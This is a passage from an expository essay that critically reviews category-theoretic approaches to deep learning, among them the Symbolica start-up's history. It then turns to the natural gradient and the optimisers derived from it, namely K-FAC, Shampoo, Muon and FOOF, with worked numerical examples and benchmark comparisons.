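With r₀ = 0 and r₁ as addition, the fold of the list 2, 5 is 2 + (5 + 0) = 7. If r₁ is a small trained network instead, the fold is a recurrent neural network, which uses the same weights for every item in a sequence. The two equations resemble equivariance because they determine how adding an item changes the output, but adding an item is not a symmetry of lists. Once r₀ and r₁ are fixed, only one function satisfies both equations.

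| Structure of the data | What the function must respect | Known network |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures with shifts | Shifting before or after gives the same result | Convolutional network |
| Lists | Adding an item at the front | Recurrent network that folds a list |
| Binary trees | Joining two subtrees | Recursive network |
| Mealy machines (each input produces an output and a new state) | Taking one more step | Full recurrent network |

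The first half of the theory applies only to single linear layers. For whole networks, Gavranović and colleagues move to a 2-category, which also has arrows between arrows. An ordinary arrow is a function with parameters, and an arrow between two of them changes the parameters. One such change copies a parameter into two places, which represents weight sharing. They hope this will let them give formal criteria for when sharing weights is correct, and treat nonlinear functions properly, which geometric deep learning mostly doesn't attempt.

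This is a real unification, because input/output rules for lists and symmetries of pictures do not obviously belong together. But engineers had already invented every network in the table, and Olah had conjectured the link between recurrent networks and folds in a 2015 essay, using the language of functional programming. The main text of the position paper contains no experiments, and Gavranović and colleagues present the most exciting consequences, such as networks that learn only verifiably correct arguments or code, as hypotheses. The closest thing to an application is the work of Dudzik and colleagues, who used a related structure to formalise networks whose parts update at different times.

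Later papers extend the theory both from logic to architecture and from architecture to logic. *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures* (2025) builds a network architecture to match a logical theory. This could produce a design that researchers can test, to see whether the built-in logic improves accuracy or reduces the data needed. *From categorized neural architectures to subexponential proof theory* (2026) extracts a logic from a family of architectures with different kinds of memory. The result may interest logicians working on proof theory, but it doesn't give engineers a network to train.

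### A topos for every network

A topos is a category that resembles the category of sets closely enough to have an internal logic, in which statements can have truth values besides true and false. In *Topos and Stacks of Deep Neural Networks*, Belfiore and Bennequin (2021) assign to each layer the set of activations it can have, and to each connection the function that computes one layer from another. Such an assignment is an object in a topos. Where several layers feed into one, Belfiore and Bennequin add nodes to the network's graph so that the construction still works.

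Belfiore and Bennequin conclude that every known deep network corresponds to an object in a topos. This correspondence is not specific to neural networks, because the construction needs only sets and functions arranged without loops. A spreadsheet with no circular references would also qualify. The 2024 survey *Category-Theoretical and Topos-Theoretical Frameworks in Machine Learning* repeats the correspondence as something Belfiore and Bennequin have demonstrated.

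Their theorem about training is that backpropagation is "a flow of natural transformations". A natural transformation is a family of maps between two functors, one for each object, that is compatible with all the arrows. Here the relevant functor assigns to each layer all the weights from that layer onwards, and its arrows forget the earlier weights. The update of later weights depends on earlier ones. In the example with two learners, q went from 3 to 2.8 when p was 1, and it would go to 0.2 if p were 2. Read literally, the theorem rules out this dependence, so it seems to need a looser reading in which the transformation itself may depend on the earlier weights.

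Belfiore and Bennequin describe their text as partly a "conjectural frame" for future networks. They acknowledge that neither the normal forward calculation nor backpropagation reflects the full complexity of the topos's logic. They see that complexity as an opportunity, because the topos also contains networks with spontaneous activity, which the usual networks lack. Another of their theorems concerns LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, whose memory cells they relate to three-strand braids. That connection would be much more interesting if it led to a prediction about which LSTMs learn well.

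In July 2021, tomr (2021) started a thread about the preprint on the nForum, a discussion site for category theorists, calling it groundbreaking and a trillion-dollar business opportunity. Another user, Urs, looked through the first version and found no connection between the backpropagation theorem and the surrounding text, and saw mainly a review of category theory and homotopy theory after the theorem. The preprint ended with the question "How to use this fact for functioning networks?", which Urs called the general open question.

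A third user, rongmin, was more charitable, suggesting that if a network gives rise to a topos, researchers can apply type theory and higher-order logic to it, which might help them reason about what the network does. This is a sensible aim, but a topos provides a language for stating properties of a network, and researchers still have to find a property worth stating and prove it. The revised preprint, from 2022, has more explicit theorems, but applications to understanding how several networks work together are still only possibilities.

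### Designs that begin with a diagram

Bundle networks use abstract structure more concretely, though that structure comes as much from topology as from category theory. In *Bundle Networks*, Courts and Kvinge (2021) wanted to explore all the inputs that lead to the same output. These inputs form a fibre. For example, if a function maps each point in the plane to its distance from the origin, the fibre for distance 2 is a circle of radius 2.

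In a fibre bundle, a small region of the input space looks like a product of a region of outputs and a fibre. Polar coordinates give this product for the plane without its centre, since every point has a distance and an angle. A bundle network learns an invertible map from each input to a pair consisting of an output and a point in the fibre. The output in the pair must match what the original function gives for that input. To generate inputs for a chosen output, a researcher fixes that output, varies the point in the fibre and applies the inverse map.

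Courts and Kvinge found that popular generative models were poorly suited to this task. The abstract idea led to a new architecture with a clear purpose, which most categorical work on networks has not done. It is less clear how much of the mathematics the architecture needs. Reversible networks already existed, and a designer could make the output one of the coordinates without knowing about bundles. A fair test of the geometry would compare the bundle network with a reversible network that uses a single translation everywhere instead of a separate one for each region.

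*Fiber Bundle Morphisms as a Framework for Modeling Many-to-Many Maps* (2022) extends the approach to tasks where one input can also have many outputs. It uses bundles only to guide how the problem is formulated and how the network is designed. This is a reasonable use of a formalism and can be productive even if the final argument contains no theorem about bundles.

Abbott and Zardini's *FlashAttention on a Napkin* (2024) applies diagrams to a more commercial problem. Attention, the part of a transformer that compares every token with every other, often spends much of its time moving data between a graphics processor's (GPU's) large, slow memory and its small, fast one. For 10,000 tokens, a straightforward program makes a table of 100 million comparisons and moves it back and forth between the two. FlashAttention, published in 2022, computes the table in small blocks and keeps running totals,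 so the full table never has to be stored in the slow memory.

Abbott and Zardini use diagrams to show which data sit in which memory and the resources each operation uses. They then apply theorems about combining operations to derive fast methods for attention step by step and estimate their performance. They contrast this approach with the field's usual "tinkering". Their models can account for several levels of memory, low-precision numbers and the special circuits for multiplying matrices.

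This is the most promising case in categorical deep learning, because speed is easy to measure. But FlashAttention came first, and its designers didn't need the diagrams. *The I/O Complexity of Attention, or How Optimal is Flash Attention?* (2024) also analyses data movement using standard complexity theory, which dates from the 1980s. The diagrams would clearly be worth using if someone found a faster method with them that experts had missed, or if they reliably shortened the weeks of work that new hardware can require. *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms* (2026) continues the effort to formalise and implement the algebra of deep learning.

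### Causal abstraction

Researchers have also applied category theory to interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) represents decision trees, neural networks, transformers and causal models as string diagrams, in which boxes stand for processes and wires for the data between them. This shared notation can make it easier to say what an explanation should look like, although drawing a transformer doesn't explain it any more than listing its weights does.

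Causal abstraction is one way to make this precise. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two and then adds the third. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 1, 2, 3 and replaces the activations that supposedly hold the first sum with those from a run on 4, 5, 6. If the researcher is right, the output should be (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. If the network reliably gives the predicted output for many such pairs of inputs, the two-step addition is a good abstraction of it.

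This test checks whether changing the network and then translating to the simple model gives the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change. Category theorists call this condition naturality. In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami (2025) define causal abstractions as natural transformations and use this definition to unify and generalise several earlier ones. They discuss how two popular methods fit into this framework: circuit analysis, which traces the connections responsible for a behaviour, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that are rarely active. They also generalise an earlier result on when causal conclusions drawn from a simplified graph hold for the detailed one, even with unobserved confounders.

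Researchers could in principle use that last result to judge when a conclusion from a simple model is safe. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) belongs to the same line of work. However, researchers can swap activations and compare outputs without this theory. For trained networks, the hard part is usually finding the right simple model and the activations that correspond to it, and a definition of abstraction helps with that only indirectly. In *Causal models in string diagrams*, Lorenz and Tull (2023) make fairly modest claims for their version, which they say helps with foundational questions, clarification and teaching.

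### Symbolica's change of plan

The start-up Symbolica set out to build a commercial product using category theory. In April 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that the company was creating a new architecture that it claimed would improve on transformers. Its founder, George Morgan, a former Tesla engineer, told VentureBeat that the company was "not building a model" but a description of how to generate architectures. In a forum post from that spring, *Any thoughts on Symbolica?*, a user quoted the company's website as promising explainable and verifiable models, and asked how likely the company was to produce a viable product.

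The mathematician John Baez summarised the press accounts in *Machine Learning Jobs for Category Theorists* (2024), a post on a category theory blog. According to Baez, the investor Vinod Khosla gave Morgan $2 million to prove that category theory could help, was satisfied with the result and invested $30 million more. Baez mentioned that some category theorists were worried about hype, but he was more worried about what would happen if the technology worked.

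The next day, Symbolica's research leads, Paul Lessard and Bruno Gavranović, corrected this story in the comments. Both also co-wrote the position paper on categorical deep learning. They said the company had begun about two years earlier with a different plan for symbolic reasoning, which was to learn by rewriting hypergraphs, but this approach was "eventually shown unviable". The company had turned to category theory only about five months before the comments, after Gavranović finished a doctoral thesis on the subject.

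They also reported that an engineering team had independently made progress on a text model that, unlike most language models, did not generate its output one token at a time. Both this and the categorical research had encouraged the investors. The funding was weaker evidence for category theory than the original story suggested, because the $2 million had not paid for a successful trial of it and part of the later progress came from other work.

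By 2026 Symbolica had a product, Agentica. Its job advertisement *AI Agent Engineer* describes Agentica as an agent framework for tool use, and as the latest expression of the company's plan to combine mathematics with machine learning. An agent framework, which is software for building systems that carry out tasks with tools, is much more conventional than a replacement for the transformer. The research continues, and Symbolica's *Neural + Symbolic* describes an effort to build a general program-writing engine on a "proprietary non-LLM categorical architecture" (an LLM is a large language model).

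The architecture may still work, since start-ups often sell one thing while they develop another. But an agent framework's success wouldn't show that categorical deep learning works, and outsiders can't tell what the category theory contributes to a proprietary architecture. A public comparison with a transformer of similar size and training compute would be far more informative than the product's sales.

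### If unification is the goal

Defenders can reply that category theory shouldn't be judged by whether it produces new architectures. In 2025 a reader asked on Baez's blog what concrete machine learning problems categories were solving, and Baez answered that category theory was better at solving abstract ones. Cruttwell and colleagues list its advantages as abstraction, uniformity and compositionality. On this view, category theory should identify what different methods have in common, so that people can learn an idea once and reuse it. Some researchers still have broad ambitions for it. Mahadevan's *Rethinking AI* (2026) proposes categories and functors as a new theoretical foundation for all of AI, and in 2026 ICML, a leading machine learning conference, hosted a tutorial on category theory for artificial general intelligence.

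I think this reply is reasonable, but unification can also succeed or fail. It would succeed, for example, if researchers proved a theorem once and then applied it somewhere new. Training Boolean circuits comes close, and would be a stronger example if the circuits turned out to be useful. Showing that two known methods satisfy the same definition is worth less, especially if the definition is harder to learn than both methods.

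The claim that category theory can make software clearer is testable. Gavranović and colleagues want libraries that check the structure of a network, including whether its weight sharing is correct. Researchers could collect mistakes from real projects and count how many such a library catches before training starts. They would have to compare it with existing packages, which already catch some shape and type errors. They could also measure whether programmers finish the same task faster or write less code, after allowing for the time needed to learn the mathematics.

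The claims about structured data could also produce a prediction. In the comments on Baez's blog, Gavranović argued that transformers can learn symmetries from examples but fail at some kinds of structured recursion. If he is right, a network with the right recursion built in should need fewer examples than a transformer of the same size and handle longer lists or deeper trees better. Recursive networks already exist, so if one of them outperformed the transformer, that would mostly support an old idea. To support the theory, a new design derived from it would have to beat the existing recursive networks as well.

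The proposed networks that can learn only well-typed functions, meaning functions whose inputs and outputs always have the right form, would be another good test. The baseline should be a language model with an ordinary type checker that rejects its invalid programs. If the categorical network wrote more correct programs with the same amount of compute, category theory would have produced something that engineers could use without having to learn the theory first.

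## The natural gradient and the optimisers descended from it

Amari set out to replace gradient descent, which most category theorists have not tried to do. His method, the natural gradient, requires too much computation for large networks. Using related methods that require less, engineers have won a public competition and trained some leading open language models. Researchers disagree about how much the geometry contributed to these methods.

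### A coin that rarely lands heads

Amari wanted to remove the dependence on parametrisation, which can be very large. Suppose a model gives a coin a probability p = 0.01 of landing heads, and the coin then lands heads. The loss is −log p, so training should raise p. A programmer could store p itself or the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which are about −4.6. The model is the same either way, but the derivative of log p is 1/p = 100 with respect to p and 1 − p = 0.99 with respect to the log-odds. With a learning rate of 0.001, an ordinary gradient step raises p to 0.11 if the programmer stored p, but only to 0.01001 if they stored the log-odds.

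The Fisher information matrix measures how much the model's output distribution changes when its parameters change slightly. It is

F(w) = average of ∇log p(y | x, w) · ∇log p(y | x, w)ᵀ,

where x comes from the data and y is a random draw from the model's own predictions. The coin model has one parameter, so F is a single number. If that parameter is p, the slope of the log-probability is 100 for heads and −1.01 for tails, so F = 0.01 × 100² + 0.99 × 1.01² ≈ 101. For the log-odds, the slopes are 0.99 and −0.01, and F = 0.0099.

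The natural gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of this matrix, so a step becomes

w_new = w − η · F(w)⁻¹ ∇L(w).

For the coin, the natural gradient has size 100/101 = 0.99 in probability and 0.99/0.0099 = 100 in log-odds. The numbers still differ, but they now describe the same small change to the model. With a learning rate of 0.001, p rises to 0.01099 if the programmer stored the probability and to 0.01104 if they stored the log-odds. The remaining difference vanishes as the learning rate shrinks.

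The direction of steepest descent depends on how distance is measured. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) explains that ordinary gradient descent measures distance between settings of the weights. The natural gradient instead uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data can distinguish two distributions. For a small change Δ in the weights, this divergence is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix. For example, raising a probability p from 0.01 to 0.011 gives a divergence of about 0.00005, however the model is parameterised.

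Amari also proved in 1998 that learning from a stream of examples with the natural gradient is eventually "Fisher efficient", which roughly means that no other method learns more from each example. James Martens, in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014), showed that ordinary gradient descent with a constant learning rate reaches the same long-run speed if the weights are averaged over time. The natural gradient can still make much more progress early on, which may matter more because training time is limited.

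### The price of the full matrix

The Fisher matrix has a row and a column for every weight. For a network with a million weights, it has a trillion entries, which take up about four terabytes of memory, and inverting it takes on the order of 10¹⁸ operations. Language models now have billions of weights. The matrix also changes as the weights change, so a strict implementation would recompute and invert it at every step. *Second-Order Optimization* (2021), a chapter of University of Toronto course notes, calls exact updates impractical for all but the smallest networks.

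The usual alternative is Adam, which treats each weight separately. It keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides that average by the gradient's typical recent size. This takes little computation, but the weights of a layer form a matrix and act together, and Adam doesn't use that structure. The methods below do.

### K-FAC, Shampoo and Muon

Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, introduced K-FAC, which makes two approximations to the Fisher matrix. It ignores interactions between layers, and it simplifies the part of the matrix that belongs to each layer. The gradient for the weight from input j to unit i is eᵢaⱼ, where aⱼ is the input and eᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes with the unit's total. The Fisher entry for two weights is therefore an average of products eᵢeₖaⱼaₗ. K-FAC replaces it with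 the average of eᵢeₖ times the average of aⱼaₗ. If E and A are the tables of these two averages, the update is

W_new = W − η · E⁻¹ G A⁻¹,

where G is the gradient arranged in the same shape as W.

K-FAC's approximation would be exact if the inputs and the error signals were unrelated, but it can be far off. Suppose a layer has a single weight and two cases are equally likely, one with input a = 1 and error signal e = 2, and the other with a = 3 and e = 0. The true average of e²a² is 2, while K-FAC multiplies the separate averages of e² and a² and gets 2 × 5 = 10. In return, K-FAC stores far fewer numbers. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million weights, and K-FAC needs two tables of a million entries each instead of one with a trillion. Martens and Grosse say that a K-FAC update takes only several times as much computation as a plain gradient.

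Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer introduced Shampoo in 2018. It also multiplies the gradient by one matrix on each side, but builds both matrices from the gradient table alone. In the version that engineers now use, L is a running average of GGᵀ, R is a running average of GᵀG, and the update is

W_new = W − η · L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4).

The fourth roots are slow to compute, so programs usually recompute them only every 10 or 100 steps. Modoranu, Zmushko and colleagues report in *DASH* that Shampoo still slows training significantly, and they offer a faster implementation.

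Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024. It relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes any table as G = UΣVᵀ. The singular values in Σ describe how strongly the table stretches each of a set of perpendicular directions, and U and V describe the directions. Muon sets every singular value to 1:

W_new = W − η · UVᵀ.

For example, if G has 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, ordinary gradient descent moves 100 times as far in one direction as in the other, while Muon moves equally far in both. Shampoo would do the same if it used only the current gradient, since 10 × 100^(−1/4) × 100^(−1/4) = 1.

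Muon doesn't compute the decomposition. It scales the table down and then repeats a short calculation, known as Newton–Schulz iteration, whose simplest form is

X_new = 1.5 X − 0.5 XXᵀX.

Each repetition pushes the singular values towards 1. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. The calculation needs only matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very quickly, and Muon's designers tuned the coefficients so that about five repetitions are enough. Muon applies the calculation to a running average of the gradient, called momentum. It stores one average for each weight, while Adam stores two.

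### Results outside the laboratory

The AlgoPerf competition measures how quickly training algorithms bring the same set of networks to a fixed level of performance on the same hardware. In 2024 a version of Shampoo won the main category, in which the organisers tried five settings of each algorithm for every task. MLCommons, the consortium behind the competition, credits the winning entry to a team at Meta. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that this entry trained the networks about 28% faster on average than the baseline, a well-tuned variant of Adam.

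Shampoo won mainly because it was reliable. It was the fastest on only two of the eight tasks, and on translation it took more than twice as long as the fastest entry. On average it was only about 2% faster than the runner-up. A variant of Adam that uses neither Shampoo's matrices nor K-FAC's won the category without any tuning. Still, the main result measures actual running time, which includes the time spent on the extra matrices.

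According to an NVIDIA technical post, developers have since used Muon to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-5, two leading open language models from China. *Preconditioning Benefits of Spectral Orthogonalization in Muon* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Liu and colleagues, who found Muon about twice as efficient as AdamW, the usual version of Adam, in models with billions of weights.

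Other comparisons are less favourable to Muon. *Delving into Muon and Beyond* (2026) found no significant advantage over AdamW in a controlled setting, although the researchers switched off weight decay, which normally shrinks the weights a little at each step. *Muon is Not That Special* (Shumaylov, Da Costa et al., 2026) cites benchmarks in which the advantage shrank once the baseline was properly tuned. Muon probably helps, but perhaps by much less than a factor of two.

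### K-FAC beats the method it approximates

Benzing (2022), in *Gradient Descent on Neurons and its Link to Approximate Second-Order Optimization*, tested whether K-FAC works because it approximates the natural gradient. If it does, exact natural gradient updates should work at least as well. On Fashion-MNIST, K-FAC reached a training loss 10 to 20 times lower than exact updates, each calculated from a small batch of examples.

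Benzing then tested the obvious explanations for K-FAC's advantage over the exact method. K-FAC averages its matrices over many batches, so it uses more data, but it still did better when both methods used the same examples. It also did better on a training set of only 1,000 images, where Benzing could compute the gradient, the Fisher matrix and the inverse exactly, although the exact method did beat ordinary gradient descent there. K-FAC also ignores interactions between layers, but this doesn't explain its advantage, because it did better even in a network with only one layer.

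The explanation was damping, which means adding a small constant λ along a matrix's diagonal before inverting it. All these methods do this because inversion can otherwise produce enormous numbers. In theory, K-FAC should add λ to the whole approximate Fisher matrix, but it adds separate constants to A and E because its designers had found that this worked better. Multiplying out the two damped matrices produces extra terms that are typically much larger than λ. When Benzing used the theoretically correct damping, K-FAC did about as well as ordinary gradient descent.

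Heavy damping makes E behave almost like a constant, which leaves

W_new = W − η · G (A + λI)⁻¹.

Benzing calls this method FOOF and describes it as gradient descent on neurons instead of weights. Suppose a unit's only input is 10 and its output is too high by 1. Its weight should fall by 0.1. The ordinary gradient is 10, and dividing it by A = 10² gives 0.1. If the input is 0.1, the weight should fall by 10. The gradient is then 0.1, and dividing it by A = 0.1² gives 10. Ordinary gradient descent makes the larger change when the input is large, even though a smaller one is needed. In most of Benzing's tests, FOOF made more progress per step than K-FAC, and each step was about 1.5 times as fast.

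FOOF doesn't use the model's output distribution, so it is not a natural gradient method. But it keeps one of K-FAC's two tables, and it still measures a change in the weights by its effect, though on a layer's totals instead of the final predictions. Benzing's result therefore refutes the standard account of K-FAC more clearly than it refutes the general idea of measuring weight changes by their effects.

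Some evidence points the other way. George and colleagues proved in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (2018) that their method, EKFAC, approximates the Fisher matrix more closely than K-FAC does. EKFAC also trained better on CIFAR-10 and on autoencoders, networks that compress their input and reconstruct it. Autoencoders were the one case where Benzing found K-FAC slightly ahead of FOOF, so the Fisher matrix may matter more there. Benzing's networks were also small by current standards, and the comparison was mainly about training loss, not performance on new data.

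### Labels from the data instead of the model

Many methods described as approximate natural gradients replace the Fisher matrix with the "empirical Fisher", which has the same formula except that y is the training label, not a draw from the model's predictions. Kunstner's group argue that this change removes most of the justification for the method.

The coin shows why. In both rows of this table, the model stores the log-odds and the coin lands heads.

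| Probability of heads before the step | Ordinary gradient | Natural gradient | Gradient divided by empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 100 | 1.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 100 |

Unlike the natural gradient, which makes large corrections when the model is badly wrong, the empirical version makes them when the model is almost right. This happens because dividing a gradient by its own square turns small gradients into large steps. Averaging over many examples reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Kunstner and colleagues found that the two methods' steps could point in nearly opposite directions in a regression on house prices, though they agreed well on another dataset.

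The two matrices coincide at the minimum if the model can represent the true distribution and is trained on enough data. Large networks rarely meet these conditions. They can fit their training labels almost perfectly, so the individual gradients and the empirical Fisher shrink towards zero, while the curvature of the loss generally does not.

Adam's inventors described its running average of squared gradients as an approximation to the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. But Adam uses the training labels and then takes a square root. For the coin, this would turn both entries in the last column into 1, which avoids the absurd steps but leaves little of the natural gradient. Shampoo's matrices also come from gradients on the training labels, so a similar criticism applies.

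Kunstner and colleagues accept that these methods work in practice and suggest they may do so by adapting to noise. If a weight's gradient varies a lot from batch to batch, a smaller step is safer, and the empirical Fisher contains information about this variation. They also point out that saving computation doesn't justify using the empirical Fisher in place of the true Fisher matrix, because drawing one label per example from the model's predictions gives an unbiased estimate of the true matrix with the same amount of computation.

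### Steepest descent without a Fisher matrix

Shampoo and Muon can also be derived without probabilities. In *Towards Guided Descent*, a thesis on optimisers, Nagwekar (2025) explains that the direction of steepest descent depends on the norm used to measure the size of a step. For a weight matrix, one reasonable choice is the spectral norm, the largest singular value. This is the most the matrix can stretch any input, so limiting the spectral norm of a step limits how far the step can change a layer's weighted sums.

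We now want the table D, with spectral norm at most 1, that lowers the loss fastest. To a first approximation, subtracting D from the weights lowers the loss by the sum of the products of matching entries in G and D. If G is diagonal with entries 10 and 0.1, this sum is 10d₁ + 0.1d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the diagonal entries of D. Neither can exceed 1, so the sum is largest when both are 1. The same argument applied to the singular values of any table gives UVᵀ, which is Muon's update and also Shampoo's without its memory. Limiting the sum of the squared entries of D instead would give ordinary gradient descent.

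Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse developed this view in 2024, and it is now the most common explanation of Muon. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) lists seven existing interpretations of the method, none of which relies on the Fisher matrix. But a valid derivation doesn't show why a method is fast, as the dispute over K-FAC illustrates, so the spectral-norm explanation of Muon's speed has to be tested separately.

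Frans, Abbeel and Levine (2025), in *What Really Matters in Matrix-Whitening Optimizers?*, compared optimisers by training a language model with 162 million weights. They used the same starting weights and the same order of data for every optimiser, and tuned four settings for each. The table shows some of their results. SOAP runs an Adam-like method in directions taken from Shampoo's matrices, and AdaMuon adds Adam's division by the typical recent size to Muon. The last column is the product of the two before it.

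| Optimiser | Final validation loss | Steps needed to match Adam | Time per step (Adam = 1) | Approximate time to match Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 2.982 | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shampoo, roots every 10 steps | 2.963 | 80–83% | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Muon | 2.964 | 80–83% | 1.07 | 0.87 |
| AdaMuon | 2.950 | 74–77% | 1.07 | 0.81 |
| SOAP, update every 100 steps | 2.946 | 71–74% | 1.2 | 0.87 |
| SOAP, update every 10 steps | 2.939 | 66–68% | 3.1 | 2.1 |

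All the methods that use the matrix structure made more progress per step than Adam. SOAP also made more progress per step than Muon, although Muon carried out descent under the spectral norm more accurately. The largest singular value of Muon's updates was almost equal to the average, compared with two to three times the average for SOAP and about 12 times for Adam. Extra Newton–Schulz iterations in Muon did not close the gap. This suggests that accurate descent under the spectral norm is not the only reason these methods beat Adam.

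Frans and colleagues attribute the difference to the adaptation to noise that Kunstner's group had suggested. They compared three pairs of optimisers. The two in each pair differ mainly in whether they adapt to recent variation in the gradient, and the adaptive one performed better each time. AdaMuon improved on Muon by almost as much as Muon improved on Adam. They conclude that flattening the singular values and adapting to noise both help, and that an optimiser can do the two separately. They tested only one architecture at one size, so the relative gains may differ in larger models.

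They also found that SOAP kept most of its advantage when it used only the matrix on the input side of each layer. This resembles Benzing's finding about K-FAC, although SOAP builds that matrix from gradients and K-FAC from activations.

Shumaylov's group replaced the singular values of the gradient G with random numbers. The resulting optimiser, Kaon, was deliberately absurd, yet it closely matched Muon on small language models. They also tried the family of updates (GGᵀ)^(−c) G, in which c = 0 gives gradient descent and c = ½ gives Muon. The best values of c were above ½. With c = ⅔, for example, singular values of 10 and 0.1 become 0.46 and 2.15, so the weaker direction gets the larger step. They proved that steepest descent under a norm of this kind cannot reverse the order of the singular values, so no such norm can explain the best updates they found.

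In *Spectral Allocation*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) stopped training at several points, split Muon's momentum into its singular directions and found the step along each one that most reduced the loss on new data. The best step was small in the strongest direction and several times larger in most of the others. Gradient descent does the opposite, taking its largest step in the strongest direction. Adam partly corrects this, and Muon corrects more of it. The researchers then built a version of Muon that takes larger steps in every direction except the strongest, and it needed 13% to 24% fewer training tokens than Muon to reach the same loss.

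These results don't fit together perfectly, because if random singular values are good enough, it is surprising that carefully chosen ones save so much. But both papers found that the strongest directions must not dominate the update. *Spectral Flattening Is All Muon Needs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, since flattening the singular values keeps training stable at higher learning rates. The analysis assumes that the curvature has the same two-factor structure as in K-FAC, so it still relies on part of the older theory.

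### Whether the geometry led to the methods

Defenders of information geometry can reply that it led people to these optimisers, even if it doesn't explain why they work. It clearly led to K-FAC, because Martens and Grosse set out to approximate the Fisher matrix. Benzing then arrived at FOOF by asking why K-FAC worked so well. The later optimisers have links to information geometry too. Frans and colleagues describe Shampoo as a refinement of K-FAC's two-factor scheme, and SOAP improves on Shampoo much as EKFAC improves on K-FAC. Frans and colleagues also call what these optimisers have in common the "whitening metric", a term they take from a 2008 paper on information geometry by Yang and Laaksonen.

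The case for crediting the natural gradient is weaker for Shampoo and Muon. Gupta's group derived Shampoo from the theory of online learning, which studies decisions made one at a time, and not from the Fisher matrix. David Carlson and colleagues had already proposed descent under the spectral norm in 2015, the same year as K-FAC. Someone would probably have found Muon without Amari's work, though perhaps later. So the natural gradient led to K-FAC, but it deserves only partial credit for the optimisers that engineers now use on the largest models.

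### Other uses of the Fisher matrix

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, one bad update can ruin the behaviour that produces the next round of data. Trust-region policy optimisation, which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, therefore limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new behaviour. For small updates, this amounts to a natural gradient step with a controlled length. Its popular successor, proximal policy optimisation, limits the change in a simpler way that doesn't need the Fisher matrix. OpenAI's ACKTR used K-FAC, and Nagwekar reports significant improvements over ordinary gradient methods on continuous control tasks.

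Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, helps a network learn a new task without forgetting an old one. It adds a penalty to the loss,

(λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²,

where wᵢ* is a weight's value after the old task and Fᵢ is its entry on the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. If Fᵢ is 4 for one weight and 0.01 for another, moving the first costs 400 times as much as moving the second by the same amount. Kunstner and colleagues note that other programmers have reimplemented this method, and K-FAC, with the empirical Fisher.

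Influence functions estimate how a model's behaviour would change if its developers added or removed a training example. The calculation requires an inverse curvature matrix, and in 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues used EKFAC to make it feasible for language models with up to 52 billion weights. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) uses K-FAC in a similar way to estimate how training settings affect the final result. According to the paper, K-FAC matches the exact natural gradient, up to a constant factor, in deep networks without activation functions, but is only an approximation in ordinary ones. Accuracy matters more here than in training, because an influence estimate must be close to the example's real effect to be useful, while an optimiser only has to lower the loss, even if it does so for the wrong reason.

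## Information geometry as an account of what networks learn

Information geometry can also describe trained networks, whichever optimiser trained them. If two networks assign probabilities to the same classes for the same images, both are points in the same space of probability distributions, and researchers can measure the distance between them. Comparing the networks by their weights is harder, since one may have 300,000 weights and the other 44 million.

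### Predictions as points on a sphere

Suppose a network classifies one image as a cat or a dog. Its two probabilities add up to 1, so their square roots give a point on a circle of radius 1. The Fisher information distance between two such points is proportional to the angle between them. Raising the probability of "cat" from 0.5 to 0.6 covers about 6 degrees, while raising it from 0.89 to 0.99 covers about 14. The second angle is larger because it takes less data to tell 0.89 from 0.99 than 0.5 from 0.6. With more classes the circle becomes a sphere, and with more images there is one sphere for each image.

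This distance depends only on the network's predictions, so reparameterizing the network doesn't change it. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) cites Čencov's theorem that, up to an overall scale, only the Fisher metric stays the same when a sufficient statistic (a summary that loses no information about the parameters) replaces the data. An explanation in terms of this metric would therefore describe what a network does rather than how it is parameterized.

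### Sharp minima and the same network written twice

A long dispute about flat minima shows why this matters. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in 1997 that a network generalises well if training ends in a flat minimum, where the loss stays low when the weights change a little. The intuition is that new data shift the loss surface slightly, which raises the loss only a little at a flat minimum. Keskar and colleagues later found that networks trained with large batches ended in sharper minima and did worse on new data.

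Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, pointed out that the flatness of a minimum depends on how the network is parameterized. A network with one ReLU unit and two positive weights outputs w₁w₂x when its input x is positive. If the input is 1 and the correct output is 1, the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², and every pair of weights with w₁w₂ = 1 is a minimum. A common measure of sharpness adds up the curvature of the loss along each weight, which is w₁² + w₂² at these minima. This is 2 for the weights 1 and 1, but 100.01 for the weights 10 and 0.1, although both pairs give the same output for every input.

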